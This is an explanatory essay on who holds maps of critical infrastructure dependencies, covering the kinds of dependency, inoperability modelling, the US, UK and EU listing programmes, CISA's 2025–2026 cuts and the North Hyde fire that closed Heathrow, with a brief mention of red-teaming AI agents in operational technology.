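# Who holds maps of infrastructure dependencies, and what that means for AI

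## What a dependency map records

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. The standard examples are electricity, water, gas, telecommunications and, now, digital services. The *Infrastructure Dependency Primer*, a guide for community planners from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it in nearly the same way, and CISA counts 16 sectors under its definition. An operator is the company or public body that runs such a system.

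Infrastructure systems depend on one another. Pumps run on electricity, the electricity grid's control rooms rely on data links, and the equipment behind those links runs on electricity. A dependency map, which may be a network diagram or a database, records which systems depend on which others. A planner can use a good map to work out what else will stop when one system stops. Heathrow airport, for example, closed for most of a day in March 2025 after a fire at an electricity substation. Good maps are hard to get because operators, regulators, governments and suppliers each hold only part of the knowledge needed.

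AI models can read technical documents and propose dependencies for anyone who asks. An AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, may also work inside infrastructure. It could have access to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. Before trusting it there, an operator would want red-teaming, which is authorised testing that looks for harmful behaviour or weaknesses before an adversary or an accident exposes them. Testers who don't know that a pump depends on a data link will not think to check what the agent does to that link.

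### Dependencies and their kinds

A dependency is a one-way relation in which one system needs something another provides. An interdependency is a relation in which two systems depend on each other, directly or through others. CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, says that much of the literature uses the two words as synonyms and that true mutual dependency "seldom occurs". CISA, however, gives energy and communications as an example of two sectors that often need each other. Both can be right, because the amount of mutual dependence a map shows depends partly on its level of detail. If a map shows each sector as a single dot, energy and communications form a loop. If it shows individual sites, the loop may disappear, because the substation that feeds a telephone exchange may not rely on that exchange.

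A failure that spreads from one system to others through dependencies is a cascading failure. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, pointed to the failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite in 1998 and to the long power crisis in California. Their article also sorted dependencies into four kinds, and researchers and government agencies still use the scheme:

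- Physical: one system needs the material output of another. A waterworks needs electricity and treatment chemicals.
- Cyber: one system needs information that reaches it over a network. A fuel terminal needs its accounting and billing computers before it can send out fuel.
- Geographic: parts of several systems stand so close together that one event can hit them all. A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge.
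- Logical: any other mechanism, usually a human decision. Petrol gets cheap, people set off on holiday and the motorways fill up.

(The waterworks and the fuel terminal are CISA's examples. The bridge and the holiday traffic come from the 2001 article, long extracts of which Penn State World Campus reprints in its course material on health-care systems.)

The geographic kind does not fit the definition of a dependency well. Rinaldi and his co-authors said that the systems on the bridge do not influence one another. Traffic overhead, for example, has no effect on the light in the fibre. The cable and the power line are only exposed to the same events at the bridge. A geographic link is therefore hard to draw as an arrow from one system to another and makes more sense as a note that two systems share a location.

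The logical kind poses a different problem because it covers whatever the other three leave out. In *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024) imagine city planners who ask about a subway's logical dependencies and get three different but valid answers. The business staff talk about passenger demand, the train operators about how their timetable fits with the buses, and the station staff about fare evasion. Yu and colleagues propose looking in written rules instead, since a rule names an actor, an action and the things the action affects, which an analyst can turn into nodes and links. They also point out that the kinds overlap. For example, gas and water pipes under one street share both a location and rules about spacing and repair.

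In practice, logical dependencies mostly go unrecorded. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) found that most analyses dealt with physical and cyber dependencies and, to a lesser extent, geographic ones.

### What an edge has to carry

In network terms, each system is a node and each dependency is an edge, drawn as an arrow. To be of much use in an emergency, a map needs to record each edge's direction, the service that flows along it, how long the dependent system can last on its backup, and whether a substitute exists.

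The direction of a dependency is the easiest thing to get wrong. *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) draws each arrow from the provider to the system that depends on it, so an arrow from power to water means that water needs power. *Critical Infrastructure Dependencies* (Petit and Phillips, 2014) also starts from a provider and ends at a user. The sectors a system depends on are rarely the same as the sectors that depend on it. Petit and Phillips list six sectors on which American water systems depend and fifteen that use water systems' products, so someone who reversed the arrows would look for the effects of a water failure among the six instead of the fifteen.

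The service matters because "power to water" could mean electricity for the pumps or electricity for the office lights. Backups and substitutes determine whether losing a service does any harm, and when. CISA tells communities to ask what plans and partners they have for getting power, water and supplies from elsewhere after a disruption. Its *Resilience Solutions* lists some possible answers, such as a connection to a neighbouring water system or a second substation that can feed the same facility.

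A site plan doesn't show how long a backup battery will last. *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities* (2016), a study by Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, drew its data from 3,174 surveys of individual facilities between 2011 and 2014. A facility's dependencies also change with circumstances. A hospital doesn't urgently need diesel deliveries in an ordinary week, but it does once its generator has been running for some time.

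Here is what the edges might look like for a small fictional town with one power company, one telecoms company and one water company.

| Provider | Dependent | Service | Backup | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Telecoms | Electricity for the telephone exchange | Batteries, 8 hours | None |
| Power | Water | Electricity for the pumps | Diesel generator, 24 hours | None |
| Telecoms | Water | Data link between control room and pumps | None | Crews can work some pumps by hand |

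Most organisations instead have an asset inventory, which lists facilities and equipment but need not record what depends on what. The town's inventory would have a line each for the substation, the exchange and the pumping station, with address, owner, age and capacity. Every entry could be correct without the inventory showing a single arrow. Adding columns would not help much, because each row describes one thing and a dependency involves two. Three items allow six possible arrows, of which the town has three. A hundred items allow 9,900, and the inventory does not show which of them are real.

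Nurjahan and colleagues likewise point out that software reading technical documents can find two components without establishing a dependency between them. In one of their examples, an operator mentions in an interview that a certain pump needs a manual restart after its controller fails. Any decent inventory would list the pump and the controller, but the need for a manual restart would probably exist only in someone's memory.

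### Putting numbers on the edges

With the edges in place, an analyst can estimate how far a loss spreads. The usual starting point is a model by Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. The economist Wassily Leontief had won the 1973 Nobel prize for a way of calculating how a change in one industry works through all the others. Haimes and Jiang applied his method to infrastructure, and the quantity that spreads in their model is loss of function. For each service i:

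q_i = c_i + Σ_j a_ij q_j

Here q_i is the share of service i that is lost, c_i is its direct loss (for example, from a storm), and a_ij is the share of service j's loss that passes on to i. The sum runs over all the other services.

Suppose that a storm costs the fictional town 40% of its power. Telecoms take on half of power's loss, so they lose 0.5 × 40% = 20%. Water takes on 0.3 of power's loss and 0.4 of telecoms' loss:

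0.3 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 12% + 8% = 20%

If the map left out the edge from telecoms to water, a planner using it would predict a 12% loss of water instead of the true 20%, even though everything else on the map was correct.

For larger maps, the analyst puts all the a_ij into a matrix A and solves for every service at once, which gives q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. This equals the sum c + Ac + A²c + …, in which each term covers the losses one step further along the arrows. In the town, c is the storm's own damage, Ac holds the 20% that telecoms lose and the 12% that reaches water directly, and A²c holds the 8% that reaches water through telecoms. The sum stops there because the town has no loops. If power also lost a tenth of what telecoms lost, the losses would circulate in shrinking amounts, and the town would end up about 42% short of power and 21% short of both telecoms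 and water. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives the condition for the sum to settle, which is that A is stable. This roughly means that the knock-on losses die away as they circulate.

The town's coefficients are invented, but real ones often come from economic accounts. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) describes setting them from US government data on what each sector buys from the others. Analysts still work this way. For example, *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic Impacts* (2025) applies the same equation to power cuts.

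Financial data may be a poor measure of how much one sector depends on another, though. A water company may spend very little on a data link that it needs to control its pumps. In *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using input-output inoperability model*, Setola (2009) argued that relying on financial data can spoil the results, and set the coefficients for a group of Italian sectors by interviewing experts.

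Haimes and Jiang called the linear form a first-order approximation. Its coefficients are fixed, so losing 80% of a supplier's service does exactly twice the harm of losing 40%. In reality, losing the last working pump may do more harm than losing all the others. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) lists among the model's limitations that it ignores redundancy and does not represent change over time. Haimes and colleagues added in 2008 that the model's results are averages over a whole region, which may hide a loss concentrated in one place.

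The equation leaves out time, so it gives a 20% loss of water whether the power cut lasts two hours or two weeks. With the backups listed in the table of edges, the town would lose no water in a two-hour cut. After eight hours the batteries at the exchange run down, telecoms fail and the water supply falls by 8%. The loss reaches 20% only after 24 hours, when the generator runs out of fuel. The power cut therefore affects the waterworks first through the data link, and a planner whose map lacked that edge would have expected no loss of water for the first 24 hours.

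Later versions fix some of this. Haimes and colleagues describe a dynamic model where each sector recovers at its own rate. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio (2025), in *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems*, let the coefficient on an edge change with how badly the supplier has failed. These versions need more numbers for every edge, and operators hold most of those numbers.

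### Why operators rarely see two steps away

The manager of the town's water company knows how much water she loses when electricity is short and how much she loses when the data link is down. If you asked her what a 40% loss of power would do, she would still say she'd lose 12% of her water, because she would count only the direct effect on her pumps. To arrive at 20%, she would have to know that the telephone exchange goes down with the power. That depends on another company's batteries, which her bills don't mention and her contracts probably don't either.

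An operator usually knows what it buys and what happens on its own site when the supply stops. Its supplier knows where it delivers the service, but may not know what the operator uses it for or how long the operator could manage without it. Each therefore knows only one side of the dependency. Another company, with which the operator has no dealings, holds the records of what the supplier itself depends on.

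The questions in expert exercises can impose the same limit. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez (2019), in *Reliability of expert estimates of cascading failures in Critical Infrastructure*, examined an exercise that Norway's civil protection directorate ran in June 2014. Thirty experts from seven sectors considered a scenario in which a cyberattack shut down the country's telecoms transport network for five days. The main question for each expert was how the outage would affect critical functions in their *own* sector. They rated the effect on the energy supply as low. The assessment included a remark that small energy failures would in turn make the telecoms outage considerably worse, but no ratings of such second-order effects. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez attribute this to lack of time, as the seminar lasted one day.

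To see what such an exercise might miss, Abdelgawad and Gonzalez used a Spanish survey in which Ana Laugé had asked infrastructure managers how badly a total failure in any one of eleven sectors would affect each of the others, for outages of different lengths. The researchers put the answers into a simulation of a telecoms failure and ran it twice, once with only the direct effects and once with losses also spreading from sector to sector. The two runs gave the same results for outages of two and six hours. Including the onward losses made losses 8% to 19% larger at 24 hours, depending on the sector, and 16% to 44% larger after a week.

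Those percentages deserve some caution because they come from a model, with no real outage to check them against. The perfect agreement at short durations is partly due to the model's assumption that a sector doesn't affect others until it falls below 95% of capacity, a threshold that Abdelgawad and Gonzalez chose arbitrarily. Managers who pictured a week without telecoms may also have included some knock-on effects already, in which case the simulation counts those twice. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez claim only the general pattern, that the longer an outage lasts, the more of the damage comes from beyond the first step. That seems very plausible, because backups run out one after another. It also means that knowledge of dependencies beyond the first step, which operators are least likely to have, matters most in long outages.

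## How governments compile dependency maps

A government can identify more dependencies than any single operator because it can ask the power company, the telephone company and the waterworks the same questions and combine the answers. Whom it asks and what it asks for largely determine whether the result shows which systems depend on which. The United States has mostly asked its states to name important facilities. Britain asks government departments to describe the systems in their sectors and what supports them. The European Union requires its member states to name the companies and public bodies that provide essential services.

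### The American list of assets

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began building a national database of critical assets in 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the database grew from 160 entries that year to 77,069 in 2006. DHS had asked states and territories for nominations without a standard way of counting, so San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset while New York City entered its subway stations separately. The database also included petting zoos and water parks. The department's inspector general complained in 2006 that it contained many oddities and might be missing truly critical assets.

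In 2007, Congress wrote the database into law and required a shorter list of systems and assets whose loss would be a national or regional catastrophe. CISA, which Congress set up inside DHS in 2018, produces that list through the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program.

Each year, CISA asks the 56 states and territories to nominate facilities, and their homeland security agencies decide whether to take part. A state that nominates a facility must estimate what would happen if it stopped working. CISA then compares the estimate with minimum thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security. A facility must meet at least two of the four thresholds to reach Level 1, which is meant for losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks. In May 2021, the list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them at Level 1 and the rest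 at Level 2.

The fictional town in the previous section would almost certainly have no entry, because its waterworks could fail for a month and still do far less harm than Hurricane Katrina did.

The programme does make some allowance for connections between facilities. In 2008 the hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries, and industries across the country ran short of certain petrochemicals. DHS concluded that it also needed to list "clusters", groups of facilities that a single event could disrupt together. A cluster is closer to a dependency map than a single entry is, but it need not record which facilities depend on which. To turn the whole list into a dependency map, someone would have to consider whether each of the 1,404 entries depends on each of the other 1,403, which makes nearly two million possible dependencies.

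### What the auditors heard in 2022

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), GAO staff spent about a year and a half reviewing the list and CISA's plans for replacing it. They picked the energy, water, critical manufacturing and information technology sectors. They interviewed 12 CISA regional advisers, one for physical security and one for cybersecurity in each of six regions. They also spoke to the federal agencies responsible for the four sectors, industry bodies and officials from five states. A sixth state, California, answered in writing. GAO chose the regions and states for variety and size, and warns that the answers do not represent the whole country.

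GAO's summary reports that nine of the 12 CISA officials and all 10 infrastructure stakeholders still questioned the programme's relevance and usefulness. The body of the audit is more critical, reporting that all 12 advisers doubted the list's accuracy and relevance, including three who made limited use of it when planning visits to facilities. None of the officials from the four federal sector agencies used the list regularly. One of the six states did, to help divide up grant money, but its official called the data problematic.

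Part of the problem was that the criteria dated from a time when the main worry was a physical attack on a big target. Of the 25 stakeholders whom GAO asked about threats, 20 named cyberattacks among the most prevalent. The criteria covered a cyberattack as a single incident but not one that dragged on or cascaded, which is the kind of failure for which planners most need a dependency map. An attack could do moderate damage in fifty places and badly hurt the country without the damage in any one place crossing a threshold.

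The estimates were another weakness. One CISA adviser said that the figures for every asset were subjective and "a total guess". CISA headquarters replied that regional staff did not have to validate the estimates, but only had to confirm that each facility was operating under much the same conditions as when it joined the list. This reply didn't answer the adviser's complaint about the figures.

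CISA officials defended the programme's record, saying it had given DHS a broad awareness of critical infrastructure that it had previously lacked, along with extensive knowledge of what would follow if particular assets failed. When a hurricane approached, staff could search the list for facilities in its path and pass the results to colleagues in the region. But a senior official also told GAO that the programme no longer identified significant infrastructure that CISA and its partners did not already know about, and that everyone's time would be better spent on something else.

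CISA kept compiling the list partly because the law requires it and partly because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses the number of entries in each state to calculate security grants. The count makes up only about 10% of the formula for the main state programme, but it is one of the few parts that a state can influence, and CISA officials said that states often nominate borderline cases. A state could improve its score by nominating another facility, but not by describing how its listed facilities depended on one another. FEMA told the auditors that it, too, would prefer a different measure.

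### From assets to functions

In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, such as "distribute electricity", "provide medical care" and "supply water". It started with functions because it wanted to understand how failures cascade across the 16 sectors, which it could not learn from a list of buildings. CISA set out to break each function into subfunctions, then into the systems that carry them out and finally into those systems' assets. For "supply water", the systems include public water systems and the assets include treatment plants.

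That exercise alone produces a hierarchy in which every treatment plant belongs to a system and every system to a function. A dependency map must also show which parts of the hierarchy depend on which others. There are only 2,970 possible dependencies of one whole function on another (55 × 54), few enough for a team of experts to go through. But the answers would not help a town much, since its planners already know that supplying water takes electricity. They need to know which substation feeds which pumping station, and that information is at the lowest level of the hierarchy.

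CISA worked from the top down, and by October 2021 it had divided all 55 functions into subfunctions. It had also finished the first version of its Risk Architecture Tool, software intended to show analysts and decision-makers how the functions are connected. CISA was working on a second version as GAO completed its audit.

The framework was useful even before it was finished. CISA officials said it had informed their guidance on essential workers during the Covid pandemic. In May 2021, after a cyberattack shut down a major American fuel pipeline, CISA used it to assess how a long closure would affect other functions, such as supply chains, which need fuel for their lorries.

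Seven of the 25 stakeholders knew about CISA's new approach and supported it, but most were uninvolved, unaware of it or unsure what it was for, and could not tell where their own organisations fitted in. Five of the six regional cybersecurity advisers at CISA were not using the 55 functions or didn't understand how they would affect the organisations they advised. Both advisers in one region pointed out that CISA had not ranked the functions, which made them all equally critical.

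CISA answered that people with local duties were the least likely to know a framework designed for national and cross-sector risks. It had consulted widely when choosing the functions and then deliberately kept the detailed work at headquarters. That is a fair defence of a tool for national analysts, but CISA had reported in July 2020 that nearly 40% of the functions were local in nature. Completing the lower levels of the tree also requires facts that mostly local people have. DHS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including that CISA involve stakeholders in developing the framework and write down its goals.

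### The laboratories and the site visits

DHS has long relied on the national laboratories for modelling. The 2001 law that gave the United States its definition of critical infrastructure also established the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, which grew out of work at the Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories. The centre develops software for analysing risks that cross from one sector to another. Idaho National Laboratory describes its All Hazards Analysis framework as a way of recording facilities and their dependencies and tracing what a failure would affect. From such general descriptions, an outsider can learn what a model is for but has little means of checking how many real dependencies it contains or how often its predictions have come true.

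The quality of such a model depends on its data, some of which CISA collects by visiting sites. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2020, CISA's advisers completed 313 surveys of the physical security and resilience of individual facilities and 63 assessments of how well organisations managed their outside suppliers of information and communications technology.

The Regional Resiliency Assessment Program comes closest to dependency mapping, since it looks for problems at specific infrastructure that could have regional or national consequences. CISA completed 12 of these assessments that year. Each typically takes about a year of collecting and analysing data, followed by technical help, so covering the country this way would take a very long time.

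### CISA after the cuts

The law behind the American list is still in force, but much of the policy around it has changed. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that since 2006 had let government and industry discuss infrastructure confidentially. Confidentiality matters for mapping because a telephone company is unlikely to explain how long its batteries last if competitors or journalists can read the minutes. A few days later President Trump signed an executive order calling on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness.

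The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 22, which set out how federal agencies should divide the work of protecting infrastructure, also stalled. CISA said in April 2025 that the government had paused the memorandum while it reviewed its preparedness and infrastructure policy, according to an update on the web page for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). CISA did not expect final guidance for agencies before June 2026, and said that by March 2027 it would finish setting timetables for its help to the sector agencies.

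A replacement for the confidential talks arrived in the summer of 2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes a new advisory framework, managed by DHS and CISA, that has four types of council and builds on lessons from the old one. Before that, CISA, which coordinates infrastructure protection, had gone more than a year without the usual protected setting for asking companies about their dependencies.

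CISA also had far fewer people to do the asking. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, had left or been dismissed by August 2026, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). A group of Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate the effects, writing that little was known about how CISA had replaced the knowledge it lost. This is a serious question for dependency mapping because so much of what is known about dependencies exists only in people's memories. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had said earlier in the year that he planned to hire about 300 people.

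In late August CISA stopped offering operators six kinds of free cybersecurity assessment. *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) attributed the decision to workload concerns. According to *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026), CISA said it was cutting redundant services. Both explanations could be true, and either way CISA's staff will have fewer occasions to meet with operators.

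The administration's budget request for 2027 goes further. It would cut $18.5 million from the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, most of its budget, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Another part of CISA's National Risk Management Center, the office that published the 55 functions, would lose more than half of its $64 million. But the request includes $5 million for a new National Risk Register. None of this had become law by late November 2026, when the government was running on temporary funding. Congress had responded to an earlier request for a $495 million cut by cutting about $300 million.

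The administration justifies the changes in *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the budget, as returning CISA to its original mission of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure. In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated effort across the government. James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape cyber policy under earlier administrations, told McKay that if there was a point at which CISA ceased to be functional, "We've reached it." That seems too strong, since CISA is still hiring and starting new projects. But modelling how one sector's failure affects another seems to fall within the agency's original mission.

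A CISA strategy from October 2026 includes a year-long schedule for reviewing the agency's capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November, Andersen described a more selective approach (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). An interagency group first identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then compared those companies with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value. About 100 companies appeared on both lists, and CISA has begun talking to them about hardening their systems.

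Andersen said CISA needed to speak to more than 100 firms, because the first 100 have so many interdependencies with others. If one of them ran a port, for example, CISA would also want to talk to the port's energy and telecoms providers. This amounts to building a dependency map through conversations, starting with the most important companies and working back through their suppliers. It should produce better information than a form that asks states to guess at casualties, but the number of conversations grows quickly. If each company had five main suppliers and none of them overlapped, the first step back would take 500 more conversations and the second 2,500. The choice of companies also suits protecting against foreign hackers better than preparing for storms, because a company that hackers have ignored might still be the one whose failure in a storm does the most damage.

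### Britain's Criticalities Process

The British government designed its method with dependencies in mind. Each sector has a lead department responsible for identifying that sector's most critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber resilience of the UK’s Critical National Infrastructure (CNI)*, submitted as evidence to a parliamentary committee in November 2023. To make the departments' answers comparable, the government gave them a common procedure called the Criticalities Process. *Improving our understanding of Critical National Infrastructure*, a one-page leaflet from April 2023 by the National Cyber Security Centre, sets out the procedure's five steps. The examples below apply them to the fictional town's water supply.

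1. Map the essential functions. The town needs a supply of drinking water.
2. Determine the systems that provide each function. Here they are the treatment works, the pumps and the control room.
3. Assess the impact on the sector if a system fails. Without the pumps, most households have no water within a day.
4. Identify the supporting systems, the organisations that run them and the relationships between them. The power supply and the data link now enter the record, along with the companies that own them.
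5. Assess the impact on other sectors. The hospital has to move patients and the fire service loses its hydrants.

The last two steps produce the arrows on the map. Step 4 identifies what the pumps need, and step 5 identifies who needs the water. States are asked to estimate the damage for the American list, which has no equivalent of step 4.

A department may still struggle to complete all five steps. The officials who oversee water can ask water companies about their pumps, but step 5 also requires them to judge what a hospital would do without water, and another department oversees hospitals. Comparing the two departments' answers would be a sensible check.

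The CNI (critical national infrastructure) Knowledge Base displays the data from the Criticalities Process on a map of the country or as a network diagram, with interdependencies drawn in. The government calls it a "single source of truth". On 8 October 2025, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis announced in a written answer to a parliamentary question (*National Security*, 2025) that its roll-out across government was complete. He said that it covers physical and "logical" systems and the systems that keep them running, and that departments already use it to work out what a hazard or an attack might affect. Here "logical" probably refers to software and data services, whereas in the 2001 scheme of four kinds of dependency it mostly meant human decisions.

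A complete roll-out means only that departments have the tool. The minister's answer gives no figures for how much of each sector they have entered, how far back along the supply chain step 4 usually goes, or how often departments update their entries. The minister also said that the government is still introducing features and bringing in more users. As described, the British method is much better than the American one at capturing dependencies. Only the officials who can open the resulting map can judge whether it is also better, and GAO's interviews show that users' opinion of a programme can be far from its official purpose.

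### The European Union's directive

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of December 2022 gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities in 11 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and food. An entity is a company or public body, so member states list organisations, whereas the American list contains facilities.

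A state must name an entity that provides an essential service on the state's territory and has its infrastructure there, if an incident would significantly disrupt that service or other essential services that rely on it. To decide whether a disruption would be significant, the state must consider how many people use the service, how much other sectors depend on it and whether alternatives exist. Before drawing up its list, each state also had to complete a national risk assessment that accounted for how its sectors depend on one another and on entities abroad.

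From all this, a state learns which organisations many others depend on. It finds out later, from the entities themselves, what they depend on. A state has one month to notify an entity that it is on the list, and the entity then has nine months to assess its own risks, including its dependence on services from other sectors. If a state identified an entity on the last permitted day, the assessment could arrive as late as May 2027. Banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure are exempt from this assessment because other EU laws cover their resilience.

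Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and that November the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 of the 27 for failing to show that they had fully done so. A country without a national law in force would have had trouble making a list under it, so some states probably entered 2026 well behind schedule. It is harder to establish how many met the July deadline. The directive requires states to tell the Commission how many critical entities they have in each sector, without naming them, but does not oblige anyone to publish those numbers. The Commission's report on how far each state has complied is due in July 2027.

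### Missing, outdated or out of reach

A planner may be unable to find a dependency on a government's map because nobody collected the information, because it was collected but is now wrong, or because it is accurate and current but stored in a database the planner has no permission to open. More questionnaires would help with missing data but would not give the planner access to restricted data.

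Water officials told GAO that the American list had been no use in preparing for a major hurricane in 2017 because it ignored what the listed facilities depended on. A large hospital might be on the list without the water system that served it, even though losing water would force the hospital to evacuate. Adding the water system would not have fully solved the problem, because the list still would not have shown that the hospital depended on it. After the hurricane, the water sector generally disregarded the list.

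Some states never supplied such information because, they told GAO, they lacked the expertise to model complicated systems well enough to estimate the consequences of a failure. Others didn't think the list was worth the time. Governments sometimes map dependencies only after a disaster, as Texas did with the links between its gas and electricity supplies after the blackouts of February 2021.

The American list is also prone to going out of date, because CISA depends on states to report changes and most of them rarely do. GAO counted the states that sent in updates or new nominations in each fiscal year:

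| Fiscal year | States that sent anything (out of 56 states and territories) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 |
| 2018 | 6 |
| 2019 | 11 |
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2021 | 14 |

The 2020 figure is unfair to the states because DHS was on a compressed schedule that year and didn't ask for updates. But 31 states and territories sent nothing in any of the five years. CISA staff have also found facilities on the list that had closed without the state noticing.

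CISA has a procedure for catching such errors. Every year its staff compare the list with a national data set and ask regional advisers to verify corrections and new nominations. One adviser said that headquarters had allowed two weeks to check dozens of assets, which was impossible. The list had a net change of only 38 entries between fiscal year 2018 and May 2021, but this is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem. States submitted 421 nominations in that time, and CISA rejected most of them, usually for lack of documentation. Very large facilities also don't open or close often.

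Facilities may change their dependencies more often than they close, and a check for closed facilities won't reveal those changes. A hospital that has switched to another telephone provider still has the same address and number of beds. To keep a dependency map current, a government would have to ask about dependencies again at regular intervals, and the published descriptions of the British and American programmes do not specify how often anyone does this.

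The third problem is access, and here the four records differ a good deal.

| Record | What an entry describes | Who supplies the data | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prioritisation list | A facility or group of facilities | States and territories | Classified; some federal and state officials have it |
| US National Critical Functions | A function and its parts | Mainly CISA headquarters | The 55 functions are public; the Risk Architecture Tool is for analysts and decision-makers |
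| UK CNI Knowledge Base | A system and what supports it | Lead government departments | Government officials with security clearance |
| EU lists of critical entities | A company or public body | National authorities | National authorities; each entity learns of its own place, and the Commission receives totals |

The only fully public item in the table, the list of 55 functions, is too general to reveal anything sensitive. Operators can't see most of the useful detail, even though much of it must have come from them. DHS also shut its open portal of infrastructure data in 2025. Governments have a reason to keep a finished map secret, since it gathers information that an attacker would otherwise have to piece together.

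According to the British leaflet, operators who help will receive targeted advice on the most critical technologies, better-informed government policy, and stronger evidence to put before their boards. These benefits could be valuable, but they depend on an official noticing that a particular dependency matters to a particular company and being free to tell that company. Otherwise, the water manager in the fictional town would still know nothing about the batteries at the telephone exchange.

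## What operators know about one another

An operator that can't see the government's map could still ask its suppliers and customers what they depend on. Two well-investigated failures show that operators can leave important questions unasked. In March 2025 a fire at an electricity substation closed Heathrow airport, and in February 2021 Texas electricity companies cut off power to some of the gas facilities that fuelled the state's power stations. In both cases, someone knew about the dependency but worked for a different company from the people who needed to know.

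### The fire at North Hyde

A fire broke out late on 20 March 2025 at the North Hyde substation in west London, and within half an hour the substation had lost all its supplies. The outage cut off 71,655 customers and part of Heathrow's private electricity network. Aircraft could still land safely, but some terminals and shared systems had no power, and at 01:11 Heathrow's chief operating officer decided to close the airport. The energy secretary and Ofgem, the energy regulator, asked the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances electricity supply and demand across Great Britain, to investigate.

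Three energy organisations had a part in supplying Heathrow, according to NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025). National Grid Electricity Transmission owned the transformer that burned, Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN) Distribution ran the local network, and NESO directed the national system. All three knew that North Hyde supplied the airport, but they told the review that they had not known how its internal network was arranged or how losing one supply point would affect it. A map of who supplies whom would therefore have shown the link between North Hyde and Heathrow, but not how long the airport could run without that supply or how quickly it could switch to another.

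Heathrow's engineers did know this. If the airport lost a supply point, they planned to reconfigure its network to draw on the remaining ones, which they expected to take 10 to 12 hours. On the night of the outage, they started at about 02:00. All the terminals had power by 10:56 and the rest of the network by 14:23, which NESO counts as within the expected time. SSEN Distribution reconnected about 42,000 customers within an hour of the outage and met the industry's standards for restoring supplies. The airport was still closed for most of a day, even though both companies had done roughly what they planned.

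The knowledge was not widely shared within the airport either. The Kelly Review, which Heathrow commissioned, found that people outside the technical team knew less about how long such an outage might last and which systems it would affect. NESO saw no evidence that the airport had rehearsed the sudden loss of a single supply point, although it had rehearsed other kinds of power cut.

Heathrow also knew too little about its suppliers. It had classed the loss of a supply point as a high-impact but unlikely event because it expected the wider grid to be resilient. The grid's engineering standards require some spare equipment but don't guarantee any particular level of resilience at an individual supply point. In July 2018, an oil sample from the transformer that later burned showed a moisture level that National Grid's guidance treated as a sign of an imminent fault. Staff recorded the reading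 but did not take the action the guidance called for. The record was in National Grid's system, where an airport planner was very unlikely to see it. A planner who had seen it might not have classed the loss of a supply point as unlikely.

Even during the outage, Heathrow and SSEN Distribution misunderstood each other. Heathrow complained that SSEN Distribution had sent conflicting messages about how resilient the airport's supply would be if it returned to its usual arrangement. NESO listened to their communications and concluded that they had no shared understanding of what a resilient supply was. The government held four calls with senior people from the energy industry on 21 and 22 March, and Heathrow joined only the last. Nobody had planned in advance for a forum of all the companies involved in operations, and one first met on 24 March.

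NESO's account warrants caution because NESO was investigating an event in which it had taken part, and because its finding that the energy companies didn't know about the danger to the airport rests on those companies' own statements. After a closure on that scale, the companies would have found it hard to admit that they had known and done nothing. Still, the finding is easy to believe, because NESO knew of no rule requiring them to find out.

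### Recommendations 9 to 12

The gap extends beyond one airport. NESO found that energy network operators do not know which of their customers the government has designated as critical national infrastructure (CNI). Departments tell most operators about their own designation, but the information is so sensitive that operators are unlikely to know about one another's. The Cabinet Office also told NESO that departments had not finished assessing effects on other sectors, the last step of the process behind the CNI Knowledge Base. Finishing it depends on a lot of voluntary help from operators.

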